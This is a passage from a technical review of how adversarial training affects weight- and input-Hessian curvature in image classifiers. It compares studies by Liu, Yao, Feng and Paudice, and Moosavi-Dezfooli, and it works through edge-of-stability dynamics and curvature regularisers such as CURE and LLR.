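Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from random initial weights for 200 epochs at each perturbation budget ε. They used a PGD attack with ten steps of size ε/4. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. They computed the top 20 eigenvalues of the Hessian of the adversarial loss by power iteration, and the eigenvalues increased consistently with ε. They found the same result for LeNet models on MNIST, with budgets up to 0.4.

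The kinks do not contribute to these eigenvalues if the examples stay fixed during the computation, and Feng and Paudice count the paper among those that hold them fixed. In the one-weight example with ε = 0.6, such a measurement returns 0.04 or 0.64, depending on which input the attack found. With a new attack at each point, the slope rises by about 0.6 between θ = −0.01 and θ = 0.01, an average second derivative of about 30. Because the theory concerns these jumps in slope and the measurements capture the smooth curvature between them, larger eigenvalues at larger budgets are a separate finding and do not confirm the bound.

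Liu and colleagues also moved the weights a short distance in opposite directions, attacked the network at both points and compared the resulting perturbations. When the direction was random, the perturbations were nearly the same and robust error did not change. Along the top eigenvector, the perturbations soon differed and robust error rose sharply. The attacker's response therefore changes most in the direction where the measured curvature is highest, so measurements that use fixed examples are likely to miss the most there. The experiment does not show whether the perturbations changed discontinuously or just quickly.

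They also looked at the loss further away from each minimum. When the budget was small or zero, they could connect two separately trained networks with a curved path of weights along which the loss stayed low. At larger budgets, the paths they found crossed regions of higher loss. This suggests that the difference between the two landscapes extends beyond the immediate surroundings of the trained weights.

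A theorem in the same paper seems to explain the rise for logistic regression. For each image, the Hessian contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. An attack lowers p, which raises p(1 − p) as long as p stays above one half. Liu and colleagues conclude that the curvature of the adversarial loss rises with ε in every direction.

The conclusion is too strong, because the proof fixes the length of the weight vector before differentiating. For example, with one weight of size 1 and the input 2 with label +1, an attack moves the input to 2 − ε. The curvature of the adversarial loss is then p(1 − p)(2 − ε)², but the theorem uses the clean input and has 2² in place of (2 − ε)².

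| Budget ε | p(1 − p) | Curvature in the theorem | Curvature of the adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

In this model the curvature falls by half, but the theorem implies that it nearly doubles. With more than one weight and an L2 attack, the theorem's conclusion does hold in directions perpendicular to the weight vector. The proof also compares two losses at the same weights, whereas the experiments compare networks with different weights. The proof gives a possible reason why p(1 − p) matters, but it doesn't predict the spectrum of a trained network.

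### Two later studies of sharp adversarial losses

Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* that attacks make the weight Hessian more influential during training. Their theory assumes that an attack does not switch any ReLU unit on or off, so the network responds linearly to the perturbation. They expand the loss to second order in the change the perturbation causes in one layer's output. One term is quadratic in the layer's weights and grows with the square of the perturbation. A larger perturbation should therefore make the gradient more sensitive to changes in the weights, and training more likely to oscillate.

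The derivation treats the layer's output for the clean image as a constant, although that output depends on the same weights. In the logistic example above, the perturbation and its square both grow from 0 to 1, but the total curvature falls because the attack makes the input smaller. Cheng and colleagues write that they do not directly prove that the largest eigenvalue increases.

Their experiment is more useful for comparing spectra. They trained two larger image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-11, on MNIST. For a clean image and its adversarial version, they made a small weight update on each and measured how much the gradient changed per unit of weight change. It changed more on the adversarial image. This measures the Hessian's effect along the update direction, not its top eigenvalue, and the direction differed between the two images. Still, it is direct evidence that the same network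 can have a more strongly curved loss on attacked images than on clean ones.

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied attackers with an L0 budget, which limits how many pixels may change but not by how much. They trained PreactResNet-18 networks, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack. The top ten Hessian eigenvalues of the adversarial loss rose with the number of pixels the attacker could change in training. Liu and colleagues had seen the same trend with a very different kind of attack, though the two results aren't fully independent because Chen Liu co-wrote both papers.

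Their theory again bounds the jump in the gradient by the distance between the worst inputs at two neighbouring settings of the weights. The usual L0 training budget of 120 pixels covers 360 colour values, three per pixel. Two such perturbations can change entirely different pixels, so they can be up to 26.8 apart in Euclidean distance. The greatest distance is 3.5 for an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 1 for an L2 budget of 0.5. The bound therefore allows much larger jumps for sparse attacks. It is loose, though, because it also has a constant part that remains at a budget of zero, where the loss has no such jumps.

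Zhong and colleagues also found larger eigenvalues with a one-pixel budget than with L1, L2 or L∞ budgets of normal size. The distance argument cannot easily explain this, because two one-pixel perturbations are at most 2.4 apart, and two L∞ perturbations can be farther apart than that. The training methods may explain it better, since each norm had its own. The L∞ network, for example, used GradAlign, which encourages the input gradients at clean and perturbed images to agree and may smooth the loss by itself. Only the L0 networks suffered catastrophic overfitting. One network trained with a one-step attack at a budget of 20 pixels had 0.0% robust accuracy, compared with 36.2% after training with 20 steps. The high curvature could be a cause or a result of this overfitting. The comparison across L0 budgets is better evidence than the comparison across norms, because it keeps the type of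 attack the same.

### Why the results disagree

Yao and colleagues (2018) and Liu and colleagues (2020) report opposite trends for a LeNet on MNIST, although both used an L∞ budget of 0.1. The choice of images and the size of the network are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement. Batch normalisation cannot explain the MNIST results either, because neither LeNet had it. The two groups did use different optimisers. Yao and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, while Liu and colleagues trained their LeNets with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Neither paper tests whether the choice of optimiser affects the trend.

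The two results may also differ because the papers made different comparisons, though the evidence is mostly against this. Yao and colleagues (2018) compared networks before and after adversarial training at one budget, while Liu and colleagues (2020) compared several budgets. Both could be right if sharpness first fell and then rose as the budget increased from zero. However, the 2020 paper lists a loss scale for CIFAR-10 budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, so its series apparently starts with ordinary training. The 2018 budget of about 5/255 is well inside that range.

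A better-supported reason is that the two groups computed the Hessians of different losses. Liu and colleagues used the adversarial loss. Yao and colleagues seem to have used the clean loss, though this is an interpretation of their text. They write that they took their images from the training data, and one caption states that the single MNIST images came from the clean training set. They mention no attack on the images before computing the Hessian. However, Feng and Paudice cite Yao and colleagues' paper as an example of measuring with fixed adversarial examples.

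The choice of loss can matter a great deal, because cross-entropy flattens as a model becomes certain. For an image with two possible classes, let z be the score of the correct class minus that of the other, and let p be the probability of the correct class. The image's contribution to the weight Hessian is

p(1 − p) ∇z∇zᵀ − (1 − p) ∇²z

where the derivatives are with respect to the weights. Both terms vanish as p approaches 1. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on a clean image and 0.6 on its adversarial version. The factor p(1 − p) is then 0.0475 for the clean image and 0.24 for the attacked one. If the scores respond to the weights in the same way on both images, the first term is five times as large under attack. One robust network could therefore look flatter than a standard network on clean images and sharper on adversarial ones. The measurements by Cheng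 and colleagues support the general point, but neither of the two conflicting studies reports both losses for the same network.

The same formula affects comparisons across budgets. Adversarial training with a large budget leaves the model less certain about its training images, which by itself should enlarge the eigenvalues. Liu and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of scale by dividing the eigenvalues by the average loss at randomly chosen weights. On CIFAR-10, this average was 2.3034 without an attack and 2.3071 at 8/255. Both values are close to ln 10 (2.3026), the loss of a network that gives all ten classes the same probability. The correction therefore changed the comparison by less than 0.2%, and it does not adjust for the loss that remains after training.

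Liu and colleagues report that the loss covered a smaller range during training when the budget was large. Since all the networks started near 2.3, those with large budgets must have ended with a higher loss. They take the similar overall magnitudes of the losses as a sign that the scale of the loss did not cause the extra curvature. But p(1 − p) depends on how certain the network is about each image, so the curvature at the end of training is very different for a loss of 0.5 than for a loss of 0.01, even if both losses started at a similar magnitude. In the two-class case, p(1 − p) is 0.0099 at a loss of 0.01 (p = 0.99) and 0.24 at a loss of 0.5 (p = 0.61). The higher remaining loss is well documented, but the claim that it caused the sharper minima is an inference, because none of these studies compared networks at equal training loss.

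The drop in eigenvalues that Yao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Their fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks were less accurate on clean test images than the original. If the networks had also become less certain about clean training images, p(1 − p) would have increased and pushed the eigenvalues up. Something else must then have outweighed this effect. For instance, the scores may have become less sensitive to the weights.

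Feng and Paudice provide some indirect support for the role of cross-entropy. Their sharpness experiments use the mean squared error, and the leading term of its Hessian has no factor that vanishes as the network becomes certain. They too differentiate the loss on fixed adversarial examples, but in their runs sharpness dropped well below the level at which it settles in ordinary training. Measuring on adversarial examples is therefore not enough to make adversarial training look sharper. The comparison is suggestive at best, because their networks were also trained with full-batch gradient descent and large constant steps.

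The difference between fine-tuning and training from scratch is harder to judge, because the learning rate changed along with the training data. Yao and colleagues started ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.01 and halved it every five epochs, so it had fallen to about 0.00000002 by the end of 100 epochs. They then started adversarial fine-tuning at 0.01 again. Large steps can push a network out of a sharp region, since gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature is too high for the step size. The network might therefore have moved to a flatter region even if the extra epochs had used clean images. Yao and colleagues report no network trained that way, so their before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the adversarial examples from that of the higher learning rate. Liu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on the same schedule at every budget, which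 makes their comparison cleaner in this respect.

The learning rate is a confound, though its effect on these spectra is only inferred. There is also some evidence that fine-tuning does not fully explain the lower sharpness, because Yao and colleagues also recorded sharpness over many epochs of robust training and found that it stayed lower than in ordinary training.

Neither group corrected its eigenvalues for weight size, so a systematic difference in weight size between standard and robust networks could create or hide a trend. Adversarial training may well produce such a difference. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which it made the weights and activations of ReLU networks sparser. It is unknown whether a difference in weight size affected either result.

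An experiment to settle the matter would start standard and adversarial training from the same initial weights and use one learning-rate schedule for all budgets. It would compare each fine-tuned network with a control trained for the same number of extra epochs on clean images. It would measure both the clean and the adversarial loss at each saved set of weights, correct for the size of the weights, and compare networks with equal training losses. Until then, the finding of Liu and colleagues is the more reliable of the two for the adversarial loss of networks trained from scratch with cross-entropy. It does not cover the clean loss of the same networks, for which adversarial training may still produce a flatter minimum.

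## Tracking curvature during adversarial training

Yao et al. and Liu et al. drew their conclusions mainly from fully trained networks, but sharpness changes a great deal during training. In standard training, the learning rate η largely determines the level at which sharpness stops rising, so a comparison of standard and robust networks has to account for η.

### The 2/η limit

Suppose the loss is ½aw², a parabola in a single weight w with positive curvature a. The slope at w is aw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weight from w to (1 − ηa)w. If a is less than 2/η, the factor 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, and the weight approaches the minimum at w = 0. If a is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

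With many weights, a quadratic loss behaves like a separate parabola along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Gradient descent therefore diverges once the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. The table shows how much of the initial distance from the minimum remains after ten steps.

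| Step size η | 2/η | Along eigenvalue 20 | Along eigenvalue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | 11% | 39% |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | 619% | 31% |

Classical momentum with parameter β changes the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, which is 3.8/η at β = 0.9. Nesterov momentum has a lower limit, 1.36/η at the same β.

### The edge of stability in ordinary training

The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, and it can keep falling after sharpness crosses the limit of 2/η. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from all the training images. At η = 0.01, sharpness rose until it reached 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, and after about 215 more steps the loss spiked. The oscillations would have kept growing on a quadratic, but the network's loss began to fall again, unevenly, while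 sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability and the rise in sharpness before it progressive sharpening.

When a VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, was trained on all of CIFAR-10 with a numerical approximation to infinitely small steps, sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Training with a step size small enough to stay below the limit throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with η = 0.16 took 329. On standard networks, any practical step size therefore leads to the edge of stability.

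The step size caps sharpness. In another run, Cohen and colleagues lowered η from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, and sharpness immediately rose again until it reached the new limit. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, attribute the cap to a negative feedback loop in which growing swings along the sharpest direction push the weights towards a region where the loss is less sharp, and the swings then die down.

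However, sharpness may rise only a little in shallow or very wide networks, or on small or easy data sets. With cross-entropy, it also usually drops near the end of training because the factor p(1 − p) from the previous section shrinks as training accuracy approaches 100%.

### Sharpness under attack

Feng and Paudice repeated this kind of experiment with adversarial training. They used full-batch gradient descent, constant step sizes and the mean squared error, the loss for which the standard pattern is clearest. Their main data set had 250 images from each of four CIFAR-10 classes. They trained four networks with between 293,000 and 854,000 weights: a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers), a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer.

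The L∞ budgets were 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, and the L2 budgets were 28/255, 70/255 and 112/255 (0.11, 0.27 and 0.44). All are smaller than the usual benchmark budgets because Feng and Paudice wanted to compare training dynamics rather than maximise robustness. The main experiments used FGSM to generate the adversarial examples.

Sharpness at first rose steadily, as in ordinary training, then oscillated while trending downward to well below 2/η. The adversarial loss fell almost without interruption while sharpness was rising. When sharpness began to oscillate, the loss did too, though it kept falling over longer periods. Both stages also appeared with PGD in place of FGSM, with 600 or 800 images, and on SVHN, where Feng and Paudice tested every network except the perceptron.

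In one standard run, with the perceptron at the smallest step size (η = 0.005), sharpness did not settle into the expected oscillation around 2/η = 400. This is probably because a shallow network trained on 1,000 images never becomes that sharp. For this network and step size, sharpness below 2/η during adversarial training is therefore not evidence that the attack had an effect.

Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness by recomputing the top eigenvector only every 100 steps and measuring the curvature along the old one in between. This can only underestimate sharpness, and the error grows if the eigenvector turns quickly. The shortcut could explain some of the oscillation between two updates, but not a decline over thousands of steps, provided the solver found the true top eigenvector at each update.

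In adversarial training, the attack changes the training images at every step, so the loss that gradient descent minimizes keeps changing. To test whether this alone explains the decline in sharpness, Feng and Paudice trained the convolutional network with small random perturbations in place of attacks. Sharpness then behaved much as in ordinary training, so a changing loss is not enough to produce the decline.

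The test is weaker evidence that the adversarial direction itself matters. In a network with thousands of inputs, the effects of random changes mostly cancel out, as they did for the linear unit in the first section, so the random perturbations may have changed the loss too little. A stricter control would use random perturbations large enough to raise the loss as much as the attack does.

The oscillating loss is harder to explain, because gradient descent on a quadratic converges when sharpness is far below 2/η. The adversarial loss has kinks that a Hessian computed on fixed examples misses, and these could keep the loss oscillating. If so, the low sharpness readings show that the loss has low curvature on a given set of adversarial examples, but not that the adversarial loss itself is smooth.

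### A model with two weights

To show how an attack can lower sharpness, Feng and Paudice adapted a model from Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*. It has two weights, x and y, and predicts y(x + z) from an input z. The only training example has input 0 and target 0. An attacker may add δ to the input, with |δ| at most c, so training minimises the maximum over δ of

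ℓ((x + δ)y)

Here ℓ is the Huber loss, which equals s²/2 if |s| ≤ 1 and |s| − ½ otherwise. The attacker maximizes the loss by pushing x + δ as far from zero as possible, which gives an adversarial loss of ℓ((|x| + c)y).

Without an attacker, the loss is zero on both axes, where xy = 0, and the sharpness at a point (0, y) is y². With c = 0.1, the attacker raises the product at (0, 14) from 0 to 1.4 and the loss from 0 to 0.9. Since |x| + c is never zero, the adversarial loss is zero only when y = 0. The whole x-axis therefore still minimises the loss, but the origin is the only point on the y-axis that does.

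The updates show where training ends up. While (|x| + c)|y| is at most 1, gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

x → x − η sign(x)(|x| + c)y²

y → (1 − η(|x| + c)²)y

The feedback loop is simplest when c = 0. Suppose training arrives near the y-axis with y² above 2/η. Then x overshoots zero by a little more at each step. As |x| grows, the second update shrinks y faster, until y² drops below 2/η. After that, x decays to zero and y stops changing, which leaves sharpness just below 2/η.

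If c is positive, y keeps shrinking even when x is zero, because the second update then multiplies y by 1 − ηc². Training continues until y reaches zero. Feng and Paudice prove that, for small enough step sizes, the final sharpness is of order η + c². Their proof assumes that training never lands exactly on a point where the adversarial loss lacks a second derivative.

For η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, 2/η is 200 and η + c² is 0.02. The ratio is 10,000, up to the constant that the order notation omits. The table shows the results of applying the update rules from two starting points.

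| Start (x, y) | Budget c | End (x, y) | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 17) | 0 | (0, 14.1) | about 199 |
| (8, 17) | 0.1 | (0, 0) | 0.01 |
| (17, 8) | 0.1 | (14.0, 0) | about 199 |

The theorem requires y to start out larger than x, so it does not cover the last row. In the model of Ahn and colleagues, this assumption loses no generality because x and y are interchangeable, but the attack breaks the symmetry by acting only on x. When training starts from (17, 8), x stays positive, so the adversarial loss is ℓ((x + 0.1)y). This is the original model with x shifted by 0.1, and training ends at the edge of stability. The attack changes which points are minimisers, but some of the remaining ones are still very sharp, and whether training reaches them depends on the starting point.

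The decline in the second row is also slow. Near the end, each step multiplies y by 0.9999, so y takes about 7,000 steps to halve. With c = 0.01, halving would take about 100 times as long. The theorem describes the limit of infinitely long training, so a finite run can end with much higher sharpness.

The model is too simple to explain the network experiments. With y = 0, its prediction no longer depends on the input. This is a perfect solution only because there is a single example, with target 0. A classifier with several classes cannot flatten its loss this way without giving every image the same prediction.

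The model also fails to reproduce the difference between attacks and random noise. If δ is +c or −c at random, the second update still shrinks y on average, and sharpness ends up low. With only one input, a random change is as large as an adversarial one, and there are no other inputs whose changes could cancel its effect.

Final sharpness can also be low without adversarial training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that other simple objectives, such as matrix factorisation, often end further below 2/η than neural networks do. Feng and Paudice leave a general mechanism to future work and suggest that it may resemble the feedback loop in ordinary training.

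### From full batches to ordinary runs

Almost all adversarial training uses minibatches, which lower sharpness even without adversarial examples. Cohen and colleagues note that under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small batch, sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value. Smaller batches and larger steps both lead to flatter regions.

*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) argues that the relevant quantity for SGD is "batch sharpness". For a batch with gradient g and Hessian H, it compares the curvature along the gradient with the gradient's squared length, both averaged over batches:

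batch sharpness = average of gᵀHg / average of gᵀg

This ratio determines whether a step reduces the loss on its own batch. To second order, the step changes that loss by −ηgᵀg + ½η²gᵀHg, which is negative on average only if batch sharpness is below 2/η. In the paper's experiments, SGD became unstable when batch sharpness reached 2/η, even if the sharpness of the full training loss was still lower. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) calls the difference between these two sharpness values the stochastic sharpness gap. Minibatch training can therefore leave a robust network's full-loss sharpness well below 2/η even if the attack did nothing to lower it.

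The small data set is another limitation. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that progressive sharpening is stronger with more training data, deeper networks and larger batches. Feng and Paudice used only 600 to 1,000 images, while the full CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000. With the full set, sharpening might be strong enough to offset the decline, or the decline might start later.

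### Flatter or sharper minima

Feng and Paudice's experiments support the view that adversarial training flattens the loss, at least with full batches, constant steps and squared error. They do not refute Liu and colleagues' finding of sharper minima. Both groups used L∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, so attack size does not explain the disagreement.

The late drop in sharpness under cross-entropy may explain part of the difference between the two results. Liu and colleagues may have compared standard networks after that drop with robust networks whose predictions stayed too uncertain for sharpness to drop. Sharpness does not drop this way with squared error, so in Feng and Paudice's experiments it mostly stayed near 2/η for standard networks, while it fell below that value for robust ones. This explanation fits both results, but neither group tried the other's loss function.

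Liu and colleagues cut the learning rate twice on CIFAR-10. For plain full-batch gradient descent, these cuts would raise the stability limit on the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 20 to 2,000. Their final eigenvalues may partly reflect how far each network sharpened after the cuts, and networks trained with different perturbation budgets may have sharpened at different speeds.

In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, the limit instead fell from about 100 million at the end of ordinary training to 200 at the start of adversarial fine-tuning. These figures are only a rough guide because the training used momentum and minibatches.

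### What to log during a run

A single reading at the end of training cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of the step size. The following records make it possible:

- The step size, momentum and batch size at every reading, with extra readings just before and after each cut in the learning rate.
- The sharpness of the clean loss and of the adversarial loss, on the same fixed set of images each time. Feng and Paudice's interval of 100 steps is a reasonable choice. Because sharpness oscillates, an average over several readings is more reliable than any one of them.
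- Batch sharpness, if training uses minibatches. It takes one Hessian-vector product per sampled batch, with the adversarial examples for that batch held fixed.
- The clean and adversarial training losses and, with cross-entropy, the average of p(1 − p) on clean and attacked images. If sharpness and this average fall together, growing certainty is the likely cause.
- Robust accuracy on held-out images at the same steps, so that changes in curvature can be matched with robust or catastrophic overfitting.
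- The second-difference check described earlier, at a few stages of training, to see how much curvature the fixed examples leave out.
- The same sharpness readings from a standard run with the same initial weights, batches and learning-rate schedule. A decline that also appears in this run is not due to the attack.

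## Measuring curvature with respect to the input

Published studies disagree about the weight Hessian, but they mostly agree that adversarial training makes the eigenvalues of the input Hessian smaller. For common image classifiers, the input Hessian also has a short formula, which helps in judging whether small eigenvalues indicate robustness.

### A formula for the input Hessian

Let z(x) be the list of C class scores that a network computes for an input x, and let p be the probabilities that the softmax function makes from those scores. Write the label y as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With respect to the scores, the cross-entropy loss has gradient p − y and the matrix of second derivatives

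S = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose the network has only convolutional, fully connected and ReLU layers, perhaps with batch normalisation in evaluation mode. Its inputs then fall into regions within which no ReLU unit switches on or off, and inside each region the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The Jacobian J, with one row per class and one column per input coordinate, contains the rates at which the scores change. Since J is constant within a region, the chain rule gives

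∇ₓℓ = Jᵀ(p − y)

∇²ₓℓ = JᵀSJ

These formulas hold at almost every input. The exceptions are the boundaries between regions.

For any list v of C numbers, vᵀSv equals Σ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σ pᵢvᵢ)². This is the variance of vᵢ when class i is drawn with probability pᵢ. A variance is never negative, so the input Hessian JᵀSJ has no negative eigenvalues. The variance is zero if all entries of v are equal, so S, and therefore JᵀSJ, has rank at most C − 1. For CIFAR-10, at most 9 of the 3,072 eigenvalues can be nonzero. Yao and colleagues proved in 2018 that the eigenvalues are never negative, and gave a slightly looser bound of C on the rank.

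J appears once in the gradient and twice in the Hessian, so if the probabilities stay the same, halving J halves the slope and divides the curvature by four. With two classes, let m be the score of the correct class minus that of the other, and let w be the gradient of m with respect to the input. The slope of the loss is (1 − p)‖w‖, where p is the probability of the correct class, and the only non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian is p(1 − p)‖w‖². The table shows three versions of such a model, each linear in the input. The last column is the L2 distance to the decision boundary, m/‖w‖.

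| Model | p | Slope | Curvature | Smallest change that fools it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2.2, ‖w‖ = 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| m = 2.2, ‖w‖ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.20 |
| m = 22, ‖w‖ = 20 | almost 1 | 0.000000006 | 0.0000001 | 1.10 |

Halving w while keeping the margin fixed doubles the distance. The last model is the first model with all its scores multiplied by ten. It gives every input the same label as the first model does and is just as easy to fool, but its curvature is close to zero because S is close to zero.

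S can have a large effect in real networks. For one of Yao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was 2.69 on training images and 200.7 on test images. The network classified all of the training images and 78% of the test images correctly. Since the weights were the same, the difference in eigenvalues probably comes mostly from how certain the network was.

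Smooth activation functions such as softplus add a second term to the Hessian, the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)∇²zᵢ over the classes. This term can be negative in some directions. The first term, JᵀSJ, is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a common approximation to the Hessian.

### Why the loss is not convex

The loss of a ReLU network can be non-convex in the input even if its second derivative is never negative where it exists, because the slope can jump at kinks. A smooth function with no negative curvature is always convex. Suppose the score gap is m = max(x, 0), so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The loss is constant for negative x and curves upward for positive x, but its slope drops from 0 to −0.5 at x = 0. The loss at −1, 0 and 1 is 0.693, 0.693 and 0.313. The middle value exceeds the average of the outer two, 0.503, so the loss is not convex.

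PGD can therefore still get stuck at a poor local maximum, even though the Hessian shows no downward curvature. The exact Hessian at one input also contains no information about kinks nearby. A finite difference does pick them up:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

In the example, stepping from x = −0.1 to x = 0.1 gives a curvature of −2.4, while the exact value at the starting point is 0. The result depends on the step h, so a useful h is about as long as the changes an attacker can make.

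### Input spectra before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured input spectra with finite differences for this reason. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, for 20 and 10 epochs respectively, on examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. They averaged the sorted eigenvalues over 100 random test images. Fine-tuning strongly reduced the eigenvalues on both data sets. Only a few had been large before fine-tuning, as the low rank of JᵀSJ would suggest.

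Adversarial training usually makes a network's predictions less confident, which by itself would increase S. The drop therefore probably came from a smaller J or milder kinks.

Fine-tuning also changed the gap in accuracy between a weaker attack and a stronger one. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
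| DeepFool, L∞ version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

When the loss is nearly linear in the input, a single gradient step produces most of the increase in loss that an attack can achieve. On the original network, the gradient changes direction within a short distance, so an attack has to recompute it along the way.

### From curvature to the smallest attack

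The same paper links curvature to robustness through a quadratic approximation of the loss. Let t be the loss at which the prediction flips, which is ln 2 for two classes, and let c = t − ℓ(x) be the increase an attacker needs. Let g be the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian and u its eigenvector. The length r of the smallest successful L2 change then satisfies

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ r ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

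Both limits fall as ν rises, and they coincide if the gradient points along the top eigenvector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average cosine between the gradient and this eigenvector of 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

For the first model in the table of two-class models, the slope is 0.2, the curvature is 0.36 and c = 0.588. The lower limit on the change an attacker needs is 1.33, and the upper limit would be 1.58 with a cosine of 0.43 or 1.37 with a cosine of 0.90. Without the curvature term, the estimate would be 0.588/0.2 = 2.94, so curvature more than halves the change an attacker seems to need.

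The true distance for that model is 1.10, which is below the lower limit. The bound holds for the quadratic approximation but not for the loss itself, whose curvature increases as p(1 − p) grows from 0.09 to 0.25 on the way to the decision boundary. The bound therefore helps show how curvature matters, but it does not certify robustness.

### CURE, a penalty on input curvature

Lower curvature might be the reason why adversarially trained networks are robust, or just a side effect. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. To save computation, they used only one direction, the sign of the input gradient scaled to length 1, because curvature tends to be high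 there. The penalty is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

with the factor 1/h² absorbed into its weight. It takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack.

The CURE paper gradually increases h to 1.5 and states that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, each pixel would move by only 0.03 of a level. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same h moves each pixel by 6.9/255, close to the budget of 8/255, so this scale seems more likely to be the intended one. Anyone who reimplements CURE should check the pixel scale first.

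After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they compared CURE with adversarial training under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The wide network's accuracy barely changed with 100 PGD steps, at 41.1%, and was 44.5% under a gradient-free attack. These checks make severe gradient masking unlikely. During fine-tuning, curvature fell as robust accuracy rose, and the final spectrum looked much like that of an adversarially trained network.

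The experiment shows that training can achieve most of the robustness without an attack in the loop. It is weaker evidence that curvature is the cause, because a smaller J lowers both the curvature and the slope, so CURE may work partly by reducing the slope.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

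γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

An attack can change the loss by at most |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ. Unlike the quadratic bound above, this inequality is exact, though a program can only estimate γ by searching for the worst δ. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) adds both terms to the clean loss, each with its own weight. They also proved that, when the Gauss–Newton approximation is good, a small γ forces the slope to be small. This follows from the same link through J, and it means that γ could serve as the only penalty. In practice, adding the slope term helped, especially on ImageNet.

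They also retrained CURE and other methods on a larger network with softplus units and tested them all on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Their strongest attack targeted each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | 84.45% | 45.51% |
| PGD training | 85.27% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% |

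The original CURE model kept 37.57% under the same attack, so much of CURE's gain here comes from the network and the training schedule. LLR's advantage was larger on ImageNet at 4/255, with 47.0% robust accuracy compared with 39.7% for PGD training, but Qin and colleagues tested on only 1,000 ImageNet images and without the strongest attack. LLR needed two search steps per update instead of 30, which cut training from 36 hours to 7 on the same hardware. At 16/255 it had no advantage, with robust accuracy at 6.1% and clean accuracy down to 51.2%.

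Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, penalised the Hessian of the score gap f between two classes instead of that of the loss. In a ReLU network this Hessian is zero almost everywhere, so they switched to a smooth activation function. They proved that, for L2 changes, any successful attack has a length of at least

max over R > 0 of min{ R, f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ½R·K_R) }

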